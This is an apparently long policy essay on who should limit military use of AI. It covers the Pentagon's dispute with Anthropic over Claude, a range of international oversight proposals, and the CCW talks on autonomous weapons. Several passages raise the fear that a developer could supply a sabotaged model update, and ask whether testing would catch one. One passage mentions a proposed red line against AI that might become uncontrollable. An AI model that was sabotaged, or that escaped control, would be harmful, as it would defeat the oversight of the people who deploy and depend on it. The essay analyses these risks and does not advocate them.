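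American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

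That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

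On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

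The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. According to the law-firm note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also cited the company's insistence on limits stricter than the law and its "increasingly hostile" statements to the press. Neither side in the California case disputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and its cloud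 providers test every new model before using it.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused the supply-chain law. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

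The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

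The two rulings are partly compatible because they apply different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", including an American supplier with no hostile intent. But the courts disagree about the Constitution. Lin found violations of free speech and due process, whereas, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington majority found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

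By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, including in Maven, its system for analysing intelligence (BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. After the August ruling, Axios (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026) expected the government to appeal.

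### Who should limit military use

The best argument for letting the seller set limits is that it knows its product's weaknesses. Manufacturers often warn that a product is unsuitable for a particular use, and a company is normally free to turn down business. A refusal need not leave the armed forces without AI. 정 reports that Google, xAI and OpenAI expanded their work with the Pentagon as Anthropic left.

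One seller's limits do little to protect the public, because a ministry can buy from a rival with fewer scruples. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. A company with different politics could just as freely forbid the use of its model to defend an ally.

The ministry can apply one rule to every supplier, and its commanders are accountable for how the systems are used. Commanders also cannot stop during an attack to interpret a supplier's terms of service or wait to reach one of its executives. But a standard that permits "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and the ministry's own lawyers usually decide in secret what is lawful. The Pentagon can also rewrite some of the relevant rules, including its directive on autonomous weapons.

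A legislature can bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, and voters can see what it has decided. Senator Slotkin's bill would restrict lethal autonomous force and the monitoring of people in the United States. If it had been law in 2025, a contract for "all lawful uses" would have excluded much of what Anthropic objected to, which might have prevented this dispute. However, legislatures often settle disagreements with vague words such as "appropriate", which leave the decision to the ministry.

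A civil regulator has no commercial or operational stake in a model, so it can test claims that the developer and the ministry each have an interest in exaggerating. Anthropic maintained that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might sabotage an update. An independent laboratory could have examined Claude's error rates and checked whether the Pentagon's tests would detect a sabotaged model. But a regulator knows less than the ministry about military operations, and its officials are not elected to decide how a country fights.

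Different authorities should handle Amodei's two objections. Whether a model is reliable enough to attack without supervision is largely a question of fact, and a regulator or inspectorate could supply much of the evidence. The legislature should decide whether a government should combine commercial data into profiles of its own citizens, because that is a political question that would remain even if the model worked perfectly. The defence ministry could then choose among the uses still allowed.

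None of this requires a ministry to buy from a company it distrusts. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the Pentagon could simply have stopped doing business with it. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer replied that the government had to act quickly and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Her concern was a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not explain why Hegseth initially tried to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated civilian work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If so, fewer companies may be willing to tell the armed forces about a model's weaknesses.

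### Inspecting secret systems

Inspectors with security clearances can see a document only if the ministry also accepts that they need to know what is in it. A ministry that opposes an inspection can therefore obstruct it without withdrawing anyone's clearance.

In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that narrowed the information the nuclear safety board's staff could get, and Congress strengthened the board's right of access the following year. A law on military AI should include such a right from the start, covering test data, records of use and the people who operate the system. The ministry could still require inspectors to work in its secure rooms and take nothing away. Security clearances take time, so a new authority would have to start vetting its staff well before its first case.

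Inspectors could put secret details in a classified annex for the minister and a parliamentary committee. To prevent awkward findings from being hidden there, the law could list what must be public, such as how many systems the inspectors examined, how many they advised against and how often the ministry overruled them. The US government already publishes similar figures for the surveillance court, reporting each year how many requests the court granted, changed or refused. A 2015 law also requires officials to consider releasing the court's important opinions.

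In Case C, the public could learn that the army has a drone that attacks vehicles without supervision, that commanders may use it only away from towns, and that inspectors found its testing adequate. The army would keep secret which shapes and heat patterns the drone recognises and which camouflage defeats it. It is less clear whether the army should publish the rate at which the drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, but an enemy would learn very little from a single average about how to fool the drone, and voters need that figure most.

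Some secrets also affect civilians directly. Suppose planning staff in Case A discover that a certain kind of question makes the model invent casualty figures. A hospital using the same model might get invented dosages. Intelligence agencies often write reports with a section they can release without revealing the source, and a ministry could warn the civil regulator in the same way.

The defence ministry may prefer not to disclose a fault in an AI model if an enemy uses the same model and the fault is worth exploiting. The US government already faces this choice with ordinary software flaws, and officials from several departments, including Commerce, decide together whether to tell the manufacturer. A civil AI regulator should take part in any such discussion about models, because the ministry has little reason to give much weight to patients at a hospital that uses the model.

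Secrecy also makes it hard for a company to defend itself. Anthropic did not see the documents behind its designation until after it had sued. In some British national security cases, a government law officer appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who can see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the party barred from seeing it. The advocate generally cannot discuss the evidence with that party. That restriction would be a serious handicap in a dispute about an AI model, because the people best able to spot a technical mistake usually work for the company. A regulator could reduce the problem by arranging security clearances in advance for a few engineers at each large developer.

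## Models for an international body

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Days earlier, a candidate for UN secretary-general had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, 2026, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*).

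An international body would probably not license companies itself. A licence has force because the authority behind it can search a company's offices, fine it or close it down, and states rarely let outsiders do this on their territory. The European Commission can order an AI model off the market only because EU members have given the EU unusually large powers. Elsewhere, international law mainly binds states, and generally only where they have consented (Chesterman, 2021, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*).

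Governments have occasionally tried to have an international body issue licences itself. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international authority that would own the raw materials for atomic energy, run the dangerous plants and license other nuclear work. The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and rejected the plan. The International Seabed Authority gives companies permission to explore the deep ocean floor, because no state has jurisdiction there. But a state has to sponsor each company, and in 2025 a Canadian mining firm applied for American permits instead, since the United States never joined the treaty that created the Authority. AI companies and their data centres are located within states, so an international body has less reason to deal with them directly. It can set standards for national regulators, certify the countries that meet them, or send inspectors.

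### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known model. It opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for power and medicine with countries that gave up seeking the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made this an unequal bargain. Five nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check that nuclear material from their civil plants does not end up in bombs.

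The IAEA exists to keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. It has never authorised weapons or judged whether an American or Russian warhead is safe or lawful, so an "IAEA for AI" that authorised military systems would be doing something the IAEA has never done. The agency's own history, which Chesterman cites, describes it as "essentially irrelevant" to the nuclear arms race during the Cold War. A literal copy of the IAEA would treat Case A as a violation, because a civilian model has moved to a military headquarters.

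The IAEA has a good record within its narrow job. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the comparison with AI but call the agency's inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They also counted Iran as a success so far, which is harder to argue since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency has about 2,500 staff and spends roughly $700 million a year. It cannot punish anyone and relies on the UN Security Council in serious cases.

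Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with a similar bargain. Most countries would get help with beneficial uses of AI. The leading powers would accept limits because they know that their lead in autonomous weapons will not last. He considers worldwide regulation of all AI unrealistic and probably undesirable, so the agency would concentrate on a few red lines:

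- no autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control";
- no AI that carries a real risk of becoming uncontrollable or impossible to contain;
- no AI system that investigators cannot trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

Chesterman suggests putting a digital signature in the code to make systems traceable. He thinks a worldwide register would be unworkable because it might have to include every computer program. The agency would also collect information about rogue systems and receive warnings of emergencies. States accepted a duty to report serious nuclear accidents only after the Soviet Union was slow to admit the 1986 accident at Chernobyl. A board drawn from the member states would oversee the agency, as at the IAEA. Industry, academics and activists would also have a formal role.

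Chesterman wants a ban on autonomous weapons that applies equally to every country, like the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear bargain does not fit this aim, because the NPT let five countries keep the bomb. The chemical weapons treaty is probably the better precedent, since its inspectors watched both the United States and Russia destroy their declared stockpiles. But those inspectors could count tanks of nerve agent, whereas the drone in Case C may look exactly like a lawful drone and differ only in a software setting. Chesterman accepts that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, will not be expensive to build or hard to hide.

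His agency would forbid the drone in Case C if nobody had meaningful control over it. But "meaningful control" is vague enough that a defence ministry could argue that the decision to launch the drone is sufficient. In Case B, the agency's decision would depend on whether the officer really considers each recommendation, which foreign officials could hardly observe. The planning assistant in Case A crosses none of the red lines as long as it stays under control and its developer is known.

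Chesterman doubts that governments will agree to much before a disaster. When Eisenhower spoke, people were still suffering from the effects of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI had caused no comparable harm when Chesterman wrote.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. This is jurisdictional certification, and it would work in four steps:

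1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators, starting with threats to public safety.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator to enforce them.
3. The organisation examines both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and certifies the countries that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other inputs to those countries.

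Companies would still need licences, but from their own governments. In Trager and colleagues' example, every certified country would license firms that train with large amounts of computing power, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the development and release of models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. A data centre that rented its chips to an unlicensed developer could lose its own licence. The 10²⁴ threshold dates from 2023 and would now cover many models that are far from the frontier, though the proposal allows for changing it.

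The organisation could also require each country to write the trade bans into its own law before certifying it. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which governments would rather leave to others. If the bans were in law, they would apply by default, and a government that wanted to exempt an ally would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. The arrangement would still be fragile, because if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

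Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards. Ports can similarly detain ships from countries that neglect international shipping standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That is good evidence that such pressure changes laws, but it does not show how much money laundering has fallen.

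Because national regulators would inspect the leading developers, international staff would not need to see the developers' secrets. A country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, while its own courts imposed any penalties. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, argued for outside inspectors by comparing them to a lift company, whose inspection notice is more convincing than one from the building's owner. Setting standards without access to secrets would be harder. To choose a sensible compute threshold, the organisation would need to know how efficient the best training methods have become. A government could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but other governments would have less reason to accept it.

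The plan also depends on the United States, which does not license its AI developers and would fail a common standard that required licensing. Certified countries would then have to stop importing products made with American AI, and few would want to. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start first, but without the United States such a group would have much less to withhold from outsiders. Import bans would also be difficult to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell which AI model was used to design a car or write its software.

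Trager and colleagues deliberately leave military AI out of their plan. They argue that companies lead AI development and that agreement on civilian rules is within reach, while arms control is slow and often fails. They want governments to pursue arms control separately. Their definition of civilian AI covers everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for purposes such as defence or intelligence. In Case A, the developer would therefore need a licence that met the international standard, but no one would examine how the planning staff use the model. In Case B, the organisation's standards would cover the original model but probably not the contractor's software. The drone in Case C is presumably outside the plan too, although a private company may have developed it without any government's orders.

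Better civil standards might still improve military AI indirectly, because armed forces build on civilian technology. This is plausible for Cases A and B, which use a frontier model, but much less plausible for the drone, whose small model may have no civilian version.

### Relying on another country's regulator

Under mutual recognition, one country's regulator accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards for pilots' licences and leaves national authorities to issue them. Under Chinese law, for example, a foreign crew licence is valid in China if the requirements for obtaining it meet those standards.

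Mutual recognition would suit AI because repeating a test can be dangerous as well as expensive. Suppose the developer in Case A wants to sell its model in twenty countries. If each country's regulator tested the model itself, twenty offices might need deep access to it, and a spy would have to break into only one of them. Under mutual recognition, the developer's home regulator would test whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the others would accept the result. The international body would mainly check that the home regulator deserves this trust. A member that doubted a result could ask for an audit before withdrawing recognition.

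Regulators can quickly lose trust in each other's approvals, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators around the world had relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft. After its second fatal crash, in March 2019, China grounded it first and Europe followed, both before the FAA acted. The European regulator then carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI agreement should let a regulator reject another's approval in an emergency, but require it to share its evidence with the other regulators. Without that requirement, a government could use a supposed safety concern to protect its own developers.

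Mutual recognition requires regulators to have approvals that others can recognise. The American testing centre, CAISI, cannot approve a model's release, and few other governments would want to rely on the political checks in China's filing system. Mutual recognition would therefore have to begin with a few narrow tests whose results every government cares about, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

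It would be less useful for military approvals. A country buying the drone in Case C could study the seller's tests, but it would still need its own Article 36 review, partly because its army may use the drone on different terrain. In Case B, allies could share evidence about the software's errors, but one army's finding that its officers check the recommendations properly is little evidence that another army's officers do.

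### Chips and the allied bargain

Refusing to export something has little effect if the buyer can easily get it elsewhere. Afina and Lewis, writing for the British research institute Chatham House, argue that the nuclear comparison fails for this reason. A bomb requires special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is essentially software with a huge range of uses, and the growth of open-source AI makes it even harder to contain. Afina and Lewis prefer an international scientific panel like the one on climate change, or a body like the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its technical rules. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy similarly called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's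 spread is hard to control.

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training a model is a physical process, even if the finished model may be intangible. He expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses, which would make the sites hard for governments to overlook. The supply of chips is also more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making the best AI chips have between one and three. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind, so strict controls on them would leave nearly all of the chip trade unaffected.

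Belfield's reply is convincing for frontier training but weak for almost everything else. A data centre with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about eight years to train the frontier model in Case A. It would take less than two days to do the contractor's additional training in Case B, and a single chip could train the drone's model in about two hours. Chip controls also do nothing about copies of a model that someone has already stolen or published. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if training methods became far more efficient or developers could spread a training run over many small sites.

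Belfield's scheme has four institutions. National regulators would supervise the largest training runs, above roughly 10²⁶ operations. An International AI Agency would harmonise their rules, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It would monitor companies and data centres directly, unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, though Belfield sees this as a difference of degree. The agency could grow out of existing cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and would begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised.

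Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate. Under the NPT, members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards cover it. Members of the chips agreement would likewise sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A registry of who owns these chips could start with reports from just six companies. Stockpiling would not help an outsider for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. Members would also have a selfish reason to keep to the agreement, since none wants its developers to lose business to a "compute haven" with no rules.

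The United States already restricts chip exports, but mainly by destination and customer. Under Belfield's agreement, access would instead depend on how well a country regulates AI. He argues that this would be fairer to China than the present controls, because China could regain access to chips by giving verifiable assurances. Yet he expects that the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, and it is hard to see how China could satisfy an agency it cannot join. The comparison with the NPT is weak here, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated that treaty together, while Belfield's agreement would at first be closer to an export club of allies.

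The fourth institution would build AI instead of regulating it. In a US-led partnership, allied governments and leading companies would share the cost of the largest training runs, which Belfield thinks could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid part of the cost and got limited access. The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others. Belfield ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility.

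These rankings are his own judgements, and the one on peacefulness is debatable. He argues that a rival would fear a surprise attack less, because a government could not easily persuade its allies and several companies to join one in secret. That is reasonable, but a project modelled on a fighter jet may do little to reassure a rival. The partnership could also create the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, because the governments that set the agency's standards would own the largest project it inspected.

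Belfield also drops the part of the IAEA's mandate that matters most for military AI, its statutory duty to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further "any military purpose". Belfield's agency would ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way, which leaves members free to use it in war. In Case A, the agency would check the training of the model, and the partnership might supply the model to allied headquarters. The contractor in Case B would need access to a frontier model but few chips of its own. If that model came from the partnership, the agency could monitor attempts to give it dangerous abilities, but the allied governments would probably not count choosing targets for their own armies as a dangerous ability. The scheme would not affect Case C.

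### Options for military AI

Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, start with the armed forces instead of AI developers. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published their paper, but the views are their own. They describe three places where states could deal with military AI: the UN's existing disarmament bodies, a new UN agency, or arrangements outside the UN. States could use more than one, so that a failure in one would not end the effort.

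The existing bodies differ mainly in how easily a few states can block them. The General Assembly can set up a working group or request a report, both by majority vote, but it cannot oblige a state to change its weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva can negotiate treaties, but every member has to agree. Its agenda has no item specifically on new technologies, and the closest covers new types of weapons of mass destruction. The UN Disarmament Commission produces guidelines and has taken up emerging technologies, though its members could not agree on any substantive result between 1999 and 2017. States can also use existing treaties, as they do in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons.

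Unal and Richard are cautious about creating a new agency. Some states want one, but others think no single body could cover AI, and it is unclear whether members would let the agency deal with harmful uses. Even if they did, its discussions would not cover every military use of AI. Willing states can move faster outside the UN and involve companies, but the countries most likely to misuse a weapon may not take part.

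The table applies the three options to the test cases.

| Option | How states would decide | Case A: planning assistant | Case B: target-ranking software | Case C: drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing UN bodies | By majority or consensus, depending on the body | Guidance on military use of general models | Guidance on how officers should check recommendations | Talks on limits or a ban |
| A new UN agency | Under rules that members would first have to agree | Possibly safety standards for the model | Covered only if members include military use | Covered only if members include military use |
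| Arrangements outside the UN | By agreement among those who join | Shared methods of testing | Common standards for training officers | Promises that bind only those who make them |

None of these bodies would authorise a particular weapon, and governments have good reasons not to ask for that. A state seeking approval would have to show its newest weapon to officials from rival countries. Approval might also protect the state from criticism if the weapon later killed civilians, since the state could say the international body had found it acceptable. A treaty that forbids a class of weapons avoids both problems.

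Unal and Richard recommend starting a UN process because it would include countries that may be harmed by military AI they don't have themselves. They also want each state to test its military AI and arrange outside audits. Contracts could require suppliers to do their own legal reviews, although the state would remain responsible for the official review.

Their most practical suggestion may be to help developing countries review new weapons, since few states are known to do so regularly. If a small country wanted to buy the drone in Case C, visiting experts could help it test whether the drone distinguishes army lorries from the civilian lorries on that country's roads. The country would still decide whether to buy the drone, and the experts would not need to see anyone else's secrets.

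## What governments have agreed internationally

The longest-running international talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They did not agree on any rules, but they told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

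### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Most governments that took a position wanted a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW parties. Midway through the conference, its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count, but according to Jurist, the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating.

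The treaty's supporters disagreed about speed. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft within a year, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States proposed a non-binding document instead, with a first version by the end of 2029.

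The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any party can block one. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the experts' mandate was then narrowed. By Thursday evening, the draft had bracketed alternatives for every important word. On Friday night, the treaty's supporters gave up their demand for a "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. Early on Saturday, the text still called on the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the phrase, and they were removed within two hours.

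Løvold's account fits what Russia and the United States had said in public, though Løvold clearly favours a treaty and the final document does not name the states that objected. The account also shows why consensus favours states content with existing law. The experts' previous mandate was about to expire, so the talks would have stopped if the conference had agreed on nothing, and Russia could accept that outcome more easily than Austria could.

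The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. They are to specify how international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to these weapons, and to consider whether that law needs developing. They must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Any one state can block either that recommendation or the decision that follows. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons had 111 parties in May 2026.

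The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. There has been some progress, since the mandate now covers a full instrument and not only its "elements", as in 2023. But the hardest question is still open, and the experts have no more meeting days per year than before.

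### What the draft asks of states

The starting point is a set of elements that the experts adopted on 4 September and the conference endorsed. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the elements' description of the weapons as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, and kill, without intervention by an operator. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing.

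According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the experts' chair recorded that a "specific group of targets" in this exclusion can be a particular formation that soldiers have identified, but not a class of objects from which the weapon itself selects. Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction, so the drone in Case C might fall outside the description if it were ordered to attack one convoy.

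The chair also said that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode might therefore count even if the army promised to keep that mode switched off. This test may be stricter than the one in the American directive, which takes into account how the service intends to use the weapon.

The target-ranking software in Case B probably falls outside the description as long as an officer decides on each target. However, EJIL: Talk! argues that the description could cover sensors and software merely because they can feed information to an autonomous weapon, which might make them subject to Article 36 reviews. It is unclear whether governments intended this.

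An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), sets out the proposed duties in detail. States would:

- review whether international law permits the weapon, and do so again after changes that significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during use;
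- ensure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- test it in realistic simulations and train its operators;
- investigate and report possible violations through their own internal channels.

The legal review is the only one of these steps that resembles an authorisation, and each state would review its own weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft said states should conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations", although many states are already obliged to do so. By September the wording had changed from "should" to "must", judging by Turkey's statement before the report's adoption. However, Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I and said it would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations.

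At a preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption, France listed the duty to review modified weapons among the matters that were missing or needed more work, and the United States said the experts had run out of time to agree on it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records their remarks. This is a serious gap for AI because the report does not clearly state when an army that retrains a weapon's model must repeat the review.

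The September report keeps the limits on targets, duration and area, 日本時事新聞 reports, but sets no numbers for them. A commander could let the drone search for targets for ten minutes or ten hours and call either limit appropriate. The report also keeps a requirement to be able to stop the weapon, but only as far as feasible. Under the earlier draft, a drone that had lost its link could have met this requirement by disabling itself.

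The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter rules that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An autonomous drone might then be barred from attacking a lorry that soldiers had borrowed from a farmer, even while the lorry carried ammunition.

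Neither the 2025 draft nor the rival proposals for the mandate, as 日本時事新聞 describes them, included a registry or an inspectorate. It is unclear whether any state has formally proposed either elsewhere in the talks. The CCW has a small secretariat, and the conference gave it one more full-time post for the extra work, but the secretariat has no power to inspect or approve weapons. An inspectorate would also meet resistance. Turkey insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, which are among the first things an inspector would ask to see.

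### What the main powers want

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. It accepts that people must control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how. It also argued that they could reduce the harm that war does, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

The United States starts from a similar position, stating in 2024 that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework" for these weapons. Unlike Russia, it wants the experts to spell out in detail how that law applies. In its November working paper, it argued that states could put a non-binding document into practice immediately, without waiting for ratification, and update it as technology changed. Both points are correct, but a state would also be free to ignore such a document. At the preparatory meeting, the United States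 suggested that states voluntarily share information about their national practice, which would make weapons reviews a little less secret.

China made no firm commitment, but said it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn beyond human expectations. The drone in Case C has the first feature but lacks the second because its model is frozen, so China's proposed ban would probably not cover it.

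Austria, part of the bloc seeking a treaty, warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing, and it wants a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. South Africa also asked for negotiations but cautioned against moving them out of the CCW. India wanted more time for deliberation and said governments should avoid stigmatising the technology. The treaty's supporters, too, wanted rules that each state would apply to its own weapons, and neither Austria nor South Africa called for an international body to approve those weapons.

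Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Governments did this in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Within days, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, but it would not bind states that refused to join. 日本時事新聞 raises the concern that Japan might accept limits on its own weapons while China, Russia and North Korea accepted none.

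### Votes, summits and voluntary promises

The other international efforts are easier to join than a treaty, and ask less of those who do.

| Track | Who has agreed | Legal force | Covers military use? | Who could refuse a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW mandate | All 128 parties | The instrument's status is undecided | Lethal autonomous weapons only | Nobody beyond the state itself |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | A large majority of UN members | Recommendations | Yes | Nobody, though the Assembly could start treaty talks |
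| REAIM summit, 2026 | 35 countries | None | Yes | Nobody beyond the state itself |
| Political Declaration | 58 countries by late 2024 | None | Yes | The state's own senior officials |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary | No military commitment reported | Nobody |
| Guterres's call | No signatories | None | Unclear | Possibly an independent overseer, with undefined powers |

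On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW parties to start negotiating on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023. Three weeks after the committee's vote, the same majority failed to get the word "negotiate" into the CCW mandate.

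The Netherlands and South Korea have led a separate series of resolutions on military AI more broadly, which could therefore cover the software in Cases A and B. The Assembly passed the first in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A second led to the informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, where governments could compare their policies.

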